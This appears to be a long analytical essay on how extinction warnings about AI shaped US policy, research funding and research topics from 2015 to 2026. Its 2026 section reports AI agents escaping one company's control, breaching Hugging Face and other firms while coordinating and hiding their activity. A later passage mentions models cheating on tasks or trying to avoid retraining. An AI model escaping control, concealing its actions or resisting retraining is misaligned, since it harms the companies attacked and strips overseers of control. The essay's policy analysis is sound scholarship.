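The American government did not fully accept this emphasis. In a speech in London during the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not existential for an older man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Biden's executive order, signed two days earlier, also took a broad view. It set out eight principles, beginning with safety and reliable testing, and told agencies to address bias, fraud, privacy and effects on jobs. It also required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results.

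The sections on bias and privacy in Biden's 2023 executive order continued the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so he would probably have included them in any order on AI. The testing rule was more a response to concern about advanced models, although leading companies had already promised tests in a voluntary agreement in July. Alarm also came from sources other than open letters. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain had given the president more to worry about.

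### What became of the 2023 measures

Presidents can repeal their predecessors' executive orders. Donald Trump repealed Biden's on the first day of his second term, and his administration stopped requiring developers to share safety test results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* describes the plan that followed in July 2025, in which the administration promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". The international meetings changed too, with Vice-President JD Vance saying at the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

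The institutes still exist, but with new names and narrower tasks. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump has ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported concerns about the center's independence after its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

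The British institute also depends on goodwill. It recently lost early access to new models after the Trump administration asked that American evaluators see them first, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI*. The 2023 warnings helped create organisations that outlasted their founding governments, but neither country passed a law guaranteeing those organisations access to the models they were meant to test.

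### A survey of local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare before-and-after measure of policymakers' opinions. It reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in April and May 2022, and another 504 between 9 May and 20 June 2023. The second survey began seven weeks after the pause letter, and the extinction statement came out halfway through it.

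| Officials' answers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

An 18-point rise in support for regulation is far too large to be chance in samples of this size. But the officials' expectations about particular effects, such as surveillance, job losses and war, did not change significantly, and neither did their support for particular policies, such as privacy rules or checking hiring software for bias. In Kingdon's terms, political will had grown without more agreement on a proposal.

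The figures for 2100 come from an earlier version of the paper by Hatz and colleagues. They are consistent with officials having become more alarmed about the distant future, but the researchers also used that question in a survey experiment, which makes the years harder to compare.

This does not show that the open letters changed anyone's mind. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the two rounds, and different officials answered each time. Comparing officials who replied just before 30 May 2023 with those who replied just after would be a better test of the extinction statement's effect, but the main analysis compares only the two years. The respondents also had little to do with national AI policy. About 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54 percent did not feel informed enough to make them.

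Attention to AI rose similarly in Congress. Hatz and colleagues cite a count of 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. The same problem of timing applies, since the count does not separate bills about ChatGPT from bills about extinction.

### 2026: warnings and security incidents

By the end of July 2026, an AI system had broken out of one company's control and attacked another company, which none had done when the 2023 statements appeared. That attack, rather than the warnings, could explain much of what governments did next. The order of events helps to separate the two explanations.

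| Date in 2026 | Warning or incident | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives selected organisations Mythos, a model skilled at finding software flaws | |
| 2 June | | Trump signs an order on voluntary early access to models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | |
| 23 July | | Two congressmen introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish their letter | |
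| Late August | Investigators report that the breach was much larger than first thought | |
| Early September | | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| Second week of September | Coxon resigns; Amodei calls for a slowdown | |
| 14 September | | Trump calls fears of AI a hoax |
| 19 September | | Trump announces an "AI Force" |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord |
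| Early December | | Congress has three major bills on advanced AI |

The administration had begun to change course before the employees wrote to it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes this to Mythos and a similar OpenAI model, which showed that AI could threaten critical infrastructure. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, backed an order giving the government early access to such models. The White House invited executives to a signing in late May, then cancelled it. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight, and it was reportedly dismissed as "just something doomers wanted".

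Trump signed a weaker version of the order in June. Companies could volunteer to show the government a model up to 30 days before giving it to other partners, instead of 90. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. Mythos's capabilities had brought the subject to the president's attention, but the link with extinction warnings had given opponents a way to dismiss the order.

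Members of Congress also responded to the Hugging Face breach before the employees published their letter. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act was probably introduced at about the same time, since its bill number is only eight higher, and it grew out of a draft its sponsors had published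 in June.

The employees' request for international work on pacing AI was more unusual, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNN it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Altman was already in Washington to meet White House officials, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*. The June order's deadline for setting up its testing scheme was about to pass.

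The administration did not take up the request. In a speech at the United Nations on 23 September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, attacked the idea of global arrangements to control AI.

In August and September, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had broken into four other companies, and Meta disclosed one such case, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. That article puts the number of agents behind the Hugging Face attack at about 1,200, while IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* puts it at nearly 700. Both describe the agents as coordinating and trying to hide their activity.

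Sanders and Casar announced their bill about a week before Coxon resigned, so his resignation cannot explain it. The proposed ban resembles the one in the 2025 superintelligence statement. That would fit Kingdon's idea that a proposal can go unused until events make it attractive, but the resemblance alone does not show that the statement inspired the bill. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that Congress already had dozens of AI bills by 14 September.

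The September warnings had a clearer effect on Trump, though not the intended one. They put AI risk on his agenda and hardened his opposition to them. Two days after Amodei's essay, the president called the fears a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy", blamed Democrats for stoking them, and asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump added AI to a list of grievances that includes the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

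The task force that followed was less of a reversal than it seems. When Trump announced it on 19 September, he repeated that he would not slow AI down, according to Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’*. He later named it the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. When its members met in November, they talked about two kinds of reporting: by operators of critical services, such as banks and energy firms, when someone attacks them with AI, and by AI developers after a safety incident. That agenda follows from the summer's breaches, and someone who did not believe AI could cause human extinction could support all of it.

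The White House Accord shows both influences. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the controls should prevent models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". That aim clearly reflects the breaches. Amodei's plan, published 17 days earlier, also included outside evaluators.

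The accord is voluntary, and Hindustan Times concluded that it adds little to what most of the companies were already doing. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told the Los Angeles Times that it lacks the specific guidelines in the voluntary commitments companies made under Biden. The accord does say that turning its promises into law may eventually make sense.

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Congress another reason to act. Democrats won both chambers, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than extinction. The law firm expects the new majorities to take up data centres, workers'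 welfare and civil rights as well as the safety of advanced models.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
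- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would formalise something close to current practice, since Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly already seek the administration's agreement each week before giving new users their most advanced models.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

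The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the employees and Amodei had asked for, and nothing in the breaches themselves suggested a speed limit. But the act is only a draft, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that Trump's resistance and the slow pace of Congress will make any legislation hard to pass.

Overall, the incidents explain the timing of the government's actions better than the statements do, but the statements help explain some of the content. The two are hard to separate completely because the statements affected how the incidents could be understood. A break-in at a software company could have been seen as an ordinary cybersecurity problem, but people who had warned for years about losing control of AI offered another interpretation, and a compulsory off switch makes most sense to someone who accepts it.

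### Who gets access to policymakers

How officials define a problem affects whom they consult. A committee investigating wrongful benefit decisions can ask claimants, caseworkers and judges, but one studying whether next year's AI models might escape control has to rely heavily on the companies building them, because outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model without permission. Company leaders who describe AI mainly as a future danger therefore make their own knowledge more valuable to governments.

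Technology companies were well represented when the US Senate discussed AI in 2023. Two of the three witnesses at Altman's first hearing worked for companies that sold AI. In September, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held the first of a series of private forums, with guests including Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Jensen Huang, as well as union and civil rights leaders. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed a letter complaining that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

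Companies do not need to talk about extinction to get meetings. Only one of Schumer's nine forums was about doomsday risks, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI involving senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. The Commission was then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt largely with present harms. Companies' wealth and technical expertise would probably have got them most of these meetings anyway.

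In 2026, the executives who warned most forcefully did not have the best access. At the White House lunch for the AI safety accord, Trump sat between Huang and Musk, with Amodei near the end of the table. Mowshowitz, in *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, cautions against reading too much into the seating, since Anthropic had two seats and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was not near the centre. Amodei had also dined privately with Trump and spent more than 20 minutes with the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Afterwards Trump said that Amodei "agrees with everyone", which suggests either that Amodei had softened his message in private or that Trump had heard what he wanted to hear.

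Leaders of the same company can also put conflicting pressure on politicians, who could hear a warning from one OpenAI executive and face an advertising campaign funded by another. Altman publicly agreed with Amodei about slowing down, but Brockman gave large sums to Leading the Future, a political fund that has tried to weaken state regulation of AI. He backed out of giving it another $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected.

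The gap in expertise between governments and companies is reflected in their spending. CAISSI has an annual budget of $15 million. Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models is worth $2 billion over five years, or about 27 times CAISSI's budget each year. Opponents of regulation cite this difference in spending as evidence that the government could never afford to assess AI models properly, but Congress could also treat it as a reason to give CAISSI more money.

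## Effects on research funding and research topics

Most research on AI's dangers takes place in universities, non-profits and AI companies. It can grow without any new law, but it needs money, computers and people willing to spend their careers on it, and public warnings can affect all three. In one early case, the open letter of January 2015, some grantmakers explained their reasons in writing.

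### How attention reaches researchers

Donors can act within days of a warning. Governments move more slowly but influence more laboratories, because scientists adapt their proposals to the wording of official funding calls. Officials often consult eminent scientists on that wording.

AI companies control many of the research jobs and most of the computing power, but their public promises are a poor measure of what their safety researchers receive. In July 2023, five weeks after Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead that research, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. OpenAI then broke up the team.

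Eminent supporters can also make a subject respectable. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy, began meeting more people who worked in machine learning in 2013. He recalls in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) his impression that most of their colleagues either took no interest in the dangers of advanced AI or avoided the subject for fear of appearing unserious. A doctoral student with such colleagues would have had good reason to pick another topic. That reason is weaker now that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have turned to AI safety. Berger and Oehlsen mention both men in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* as evidence that concern about AI has spread.

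Before researchers can study the warning that AI might kill everyone, someone has to break it down into questions that fit into a paper, as Dario Amodei and his co-authors did in 2016. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which more than 100 people from 11 countries helped to write, is a recent attempt. It drew on earlier lists of priorities, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the companies' ideas about what to study entered a document that academics can cite. The 14-member steering committee for the update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have also signed or organised several of the best-known warnings. However, a list of priorities is not evidence that researchers follow it.

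### Musk's gift and the 2015 competition

Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute on 15 January 2015, three days after it published its open letter. He linked the donation to the letter in his announcement, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted, saying he agreed with all the leading researchers who were saying that AI safety mattered.

But Musk might have given the money without the letter, since he was already alarmed about AI and had just attended the institute's conference in Puerto Rico. The letter certainly gave him a list of respected scientists to point to and a set of topics to fund.

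The institute used the money for a grant competition. About 300 teams applied for a total of nearly $100 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The field had been tiny until then. Two of its main organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had an annual budget of about $1 million.

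The Future of Life Institute could spend only $6 million of Musk's gift on its 2015 grant round, spread equally over three years. Open Philanthropy thought good proposals would go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. In July, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced about $7 million for 37 teams. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page now lists a total of $6.5 million. By either figure, the competition paid out roughly as much per year as MIRI and the Oxford institute spent together.

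Some of the winners studied topics other than superintelligence. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes three projects on teaching AI systems what people want by observing their behaviour, and another on getting systems to explain their decisions. Michael Webb of Stanford studied how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, and Heather Roff studied human control over autonomous weapons. The 37 winners also included a policy centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge.

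Two years later, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Grant holders had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The reviewers thought four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and considered nine others promising enough that the foundation might have funded them itself.

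They had also become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant. Such relabeling can raise a count of safety projects or papers without any change in the work. The average project received about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would have expected a single graduate student to cost. GiveWell suspected that the small sums had led some strong applicants to withdraw, and thought this might partly explain why the winners did little work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models.

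The letter also had some influence on government funding. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for putting similar language into one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was connected to the competition and the publicity around it, but had no specific evidence.

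### Why Open Philanthropy took up AI risk

Grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mattered more in the long run than Musk's gift because they continued. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2015 it was still part of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded.

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about advanced AI in 2007. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, then the leading advocate of that case. His technical objection was that engineers could build AI as a tool that answers questions rather than an agent that pursues goals. But he also gave a lot of weight to MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements. He assumed that the real experts had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to state.

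By June 2014 Karnofsky was guessing that they had no such arguments. He describes the publication of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that summer, and the reaction to it, as the most dramatic change. Public figures praised the book, Russell agreed that the problem was real, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools and agents. He thought the open letter was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom, but together with reports from the Puerto Rico conference, it convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

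Karnofsky wrote this account more than a year later, and people often give neater reasons in hindsight. However, Open Philanthropy had already called the conference "a major update" in March 2015, citing both the letter and Musk's gift. The letter probably strengthened a decision already under way because Karnofsky had been waiting for experts to endorse the concern, though another donor might not have cared.

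Open Philanthropy's use of the letter as evidence was odd because the letter would have raised the foundation's concern whatever the signatories meant. The foundation was unsure whether they really supported research on losing control of AI. If they did, it took that as a reason for more concern. If they did not, it took their signing without a disclaimer as a worrying sign that experts were not thinking about the question. The second inference makes sense as an argument that the subject was neglected, but it does not make the danger itself more likely.

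Musk's gift could also have discouraged the foundation, which looks for problems that other donors ignore. In March 2015 it did not know what would be left to fund after his $10 million, and it ranked preparing for pandemics and biological weapons above AI. It watched the competition closely before deciding to contribute.

Personal ties mattered as well as public statements. Amodei, then at the technology company Baidu, was one of the foundation's scientific advisers and joined the competition's review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four received grants. The foundation believed those ten would probably not have advanced without him. GiveWell also disclosed that its staff included friends and former colleagues of several applicants.

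In 2016 Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called this the biggest bet of that year in terms of senior staff's time, though not necessarily money.

| Possible effect | Evidence | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| The letter led to Musk's gift | Musk cited the signatories when he gave the money | Whether he would have given it anyway |
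| The letter and conference led Open Philanthropy to take up AI risk | The foundation said so at the time and again in 2016 | How much of its later giving depended on them |
| The letter changed a National Science Foundation call | An official contacted Russell partly because of it, and he argued for the wording | Whether scientists then did different work |
| The competition led to the DARPA programme | Only Open Philanthropy's suspicion | The whole connection |
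| The competition produced 43 papers | The Future of Life Institute's count | How many of them the researchers would have written anyway |

### Safety funding up to 2026

Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk by October 2016, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A new centre under Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, received $5.5 million of this. Open Philanthropy later made hundreds of grants.

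Some donations motivated by concern about AI helped to fund its development. Musk helped to found OpenAI in December 2015 and shifted his attention and much of his giving to it. OpenAI later put his donations at less than $45 million, which could still be several times his gift to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to influence the organisation's approach to safety. The grant was four times Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk up to the previous October. Whether it counts as safety funding depends on what one thinks OpenAI did with it.

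This is one reason why totals for safety funding are unreliable. Another is that funders announce some sums for a single year and others for several years. AI companies also rarely publish what they spend on safety research, and many safety projects, such as making a model harder to trick, also improve the product. The figures below show the rough scale of funding, but adding them up would be meaningless.

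| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy | About $7 million | 37 projects lasting up to three years |
| 2021 | Future of Life Institute | $25 million | Reducing existential risk, not only from AI |
| 2023 | British government | £100 million | The taskforce that became its AI safety institute |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $40 million | One call for technical safety research |
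| 2026 | US government | $15 million a year | Its centre for testing AI models |
| 2026 | Anthropic | $2 billion over five years | Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic's models |

Open Philanthropy's 2025 funding call was worth more than five times the whole 2015 competition, but it was still very small beside the AI industry. Berger and Oehlsen put 2024 spending on AI data centres at over $200 billion, or 5,000 times as much as the call. They argued that many promising safety projects still lacked money.

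The largest sums now come from governments and companies, which changes who picks the topics. The institute awarded its 2015 grants through a panel that read proposals from anyone who applied, whereas a company that pays a consultancy to test its own models decides what the consultancy tests.

This later growth is much harder to link to particular statements. Berger and Oehlsen mention that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis have called for catastrophic AI risk to be a global priority, but they also point to rapid progress in AI, rivalry between governments, and experiments in which models cheated on their tasks or tried to avoid retraining. Any of these could have led a donor to give more. The 2023 statements came eight years after the foundation began its work on AI, so they can explain at most some of the increase. Russell's centre and the other institutions that could absorb the extra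 money already existed.

### Safety and ethics papers, 2020 to 2025

The largest count of papers on AI safety and AI ethics comes from Roytburg and Miller, who studied how far the two fields have separated. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI safety and ethics. They searched these for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, and used a language model to discard papers that contained the keywords but belonged to neither field.

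This left 6,442 papers, about one in sixteen. Papers with only safety keywords counted as safety, those with only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. The two fields were almost equal, with 2,874 papers on safety and 2,959 on ethics. The other 609 were mixed.

The choice of conferences affects this balance. Nearly 1,500 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller searched came from the FAccT and AIES conferences, where much ethics research appears. The only other specialised conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 130. Their search also left out journals, where many social scientists publish, and the web forums and company reports where much safety research appears.

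Roytburg and Miller chart how each field grew from year to year, but the effect of the 2023 statements again cannot be separated from the effect of ChatGPT. The 2025 figures are also incomplete because two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, had not yet published their proceedings.

Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, counting only authors with at least two of these papers. For every 100 collaborations between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, there were about 277 between two safety researchers and 214 between two ethics researchers. If researchers had picked partners from either field at random, only about half of collaborations would have stayed within one community.

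That calculation allows for only two groups, although 51 percent of these authors had a record that mixed both fields. It must either leave those authors out or assign each of them to one side. In either case, many people fall between the two groups of specialists, so the two communities are not completely separate.

Roytburg and Miller also write in their summary that 5 percent of papers account for over 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results refer to the best-connected 5 percent of authors. They found that 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher ran through this group. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. The concentration therefore has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics, because a few very prolific people link the others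 in most research networks.

A different test gives better evidence of distance between the two groups. Only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five co-author links, compared with 21.5 percent when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

None of this explains the separation. Researchers mostly write with people who share their training and go to the same conferences, so any two specialities would probably show some distance. Roytburg and Miller did not compare these fields with another pair, such as computer vision and language technology, so it is hard to know whether 83 percent is unusual. Separate funders and mutual distrust may also contribute. Blaming elite statements would require evidence that the separation grew after them, which the study cannot provide because it combines all its years into one network.

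### What researchers themselves would prioritise

Company leaders and famous scientists have asked for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Two large surveys from 2024 seem to conflict on whether ordinary AI researchers want the same. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed 1,580 researchers and found that 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority (results published in 2026). *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026), analysed answers from 4,260 researchers and reported that only 3 percent were most worried about existential risk.

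The two surveys used different questions. AI Impacts asks whether safety research should get more or less priority than it does now. It defines this research broadly, as work meant mainly to reduce AI's risks rather than improve its abilities, and its examples have included policy research, making models easier to interpret, and existential risk. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still want more of this research. The London team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction but is certain that fake videos will disrupt elections might well write "fake videos", and could also tell AI Impacts that safety research deserves more priority.

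The London team also sorted the answers into 51 categories, which made every share small. The largest, malicious use, had only 10.6 percent of answers. Existential risk had 3.4 percent, and alignment and control, which many people would count as the same subject, had 4.0 percent. Advanced AI (2.0 percent), general worries about safety (1.6 percent) and loss of human agency (1.0 percent) were also separate categories. Together, these five cover at most 12 percent of answers, since one answer could fall into several categories. O'Donovan and colleagues did combine four categories about the use of AI, such as misuse and overuse, and reported that these covered nearly 25 percent of answers.

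Bias in AI systems was named by 4.5 percent of researchers, barely more than the 3 percent who named existential risk. Both figures are probably low because each researcher could name only one worry. Taking the 3 percent as evidence that researchers do not care about extinction would also imply that they hardly care about bias.

AI Impacts' questions have drawn criticism as well. Its 2023 survey asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and half answered 5 percent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect AI to bring doom. If others refused for the same reason, the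 remaining sample would be more worried than the profession as a whole. Dietterich and AI Impacts had both received grants from the 2015 competition, with $49,310 going to AI Impacts (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

The two surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts recruits researchers who have published at major conferences and in leading journals, and 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 it invited in 2023 took part. The London team invited 99,516 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories on a website for research that journals have not yet reviewed. This group included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. The team's reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the analysis were about 4 percent of those invited. With so few replies, either survey's results could be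 far from representative if people with strong views were more likely to answer.

The surveys agree more than their headlines suggest. Most respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought false information, authoritarian control and growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. The most common choices from the London team's list of harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. Most researchers seem to worry about several things, and many would support more safety research without putting extinction first, which is close to what the 2015 letter asked for. Neither survey asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which is the position of the 2023 statement.

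The company leaders' warnings do not seem to have changed researchers' minds much. In AI Impacts' surveys, the share of researchers who wanted safety research to have more priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022 and 72 percent in 2024. Nearly all of the rise came before the pause letter and the extinction statement. The 2022 survey repeated the 2016 questions as closely as was practical, according to Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). A separate survey of 524 researchers in 2019, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also found a strong majority for giving safety research priority. The 2015 letter may have contributed to the early rise, but so may the rapid progress of AI in those years.

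Opinion may have changed again since these surveys. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the London team did its survey in June and July 2024, before models that reason step by step arrived. Both surveys also came two years before the Hugging Face breach. In the London survey, researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent, against 1 percent of those who did not think so).

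Most of the London respondents also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities. More than three-quarters of them worked in universities or research organisations, so they were partly criticising their competitors. When asked how governments should change their funding for AI research, the respondents favoured healthcare and education much more than military uses.

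## The argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Proponents of the distraction argument hold that warnings of extinction take attention and money away from the people AI already harms. The 2024 surveys suggest that many AI researchers want more safety research and still worry most about disinformation or fraud, but proponents deny that newspapers, donors and governments can divide their concern so easily. The proponents include some of the best-known critics of AI companies and some executives of those companies, though the two groups want very different things done instead.

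### The argument in 2023

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made an early version of this argument three days after the pause letter of March 2023, which had cited their paper on large language models. In a reply published through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they described the harms of "so-called AI" as "real and present" and blamed the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wrote that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

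In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, and noted that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. But they objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such measures and turned the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms a privilege "that some of us don't have".

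Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made a moral version of the argument in an interview with the online magazine *Slate*, part of which Belshaw reproduces in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. Whittaker named low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe as already at risk. Waiting to act until a threat includes the most privileged person in the world, she argued, implies that threats to everyone else do not matter until then. Her objection is about who has to be in danger before anyone acts, so it could hold even while newspapers were printing more articles about biased algorithms.

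The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini is known for showing that commercial facial-analysis programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), she argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention away from present harms. She pointed out that a faulty system can put someone's life in danger without being superintelligent.

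In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two reasons. The editors thought doomsday stories encourage countries to race each other to build AI, which benefits technology firms, weakens calls for regulation and makes a war with AI-powered weapons more likely. They also thought such stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

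Some people in the industry agreed that the focus on extinction was wrong. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. At the Bletchley summit, Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, contrasted "doomsday scenarios" with immediate and tangible risks. However, Gebru and her co-authors wanted stricter regulation of companies like Meta and Cohere. Meta was also giving away powerful models, and rules against future dangers might have restricted this.

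### The argument in 2026

The warnings of September 2026 revived the argument. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, *The Intercept* published Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). She argued that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives really believe. She found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

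Gebru has repeated her case in several interviews. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. In a podcast transcript published by Duran, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was not the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Critics distrust this standard as a guide to priorities because it excludes even a famine that kills millions.

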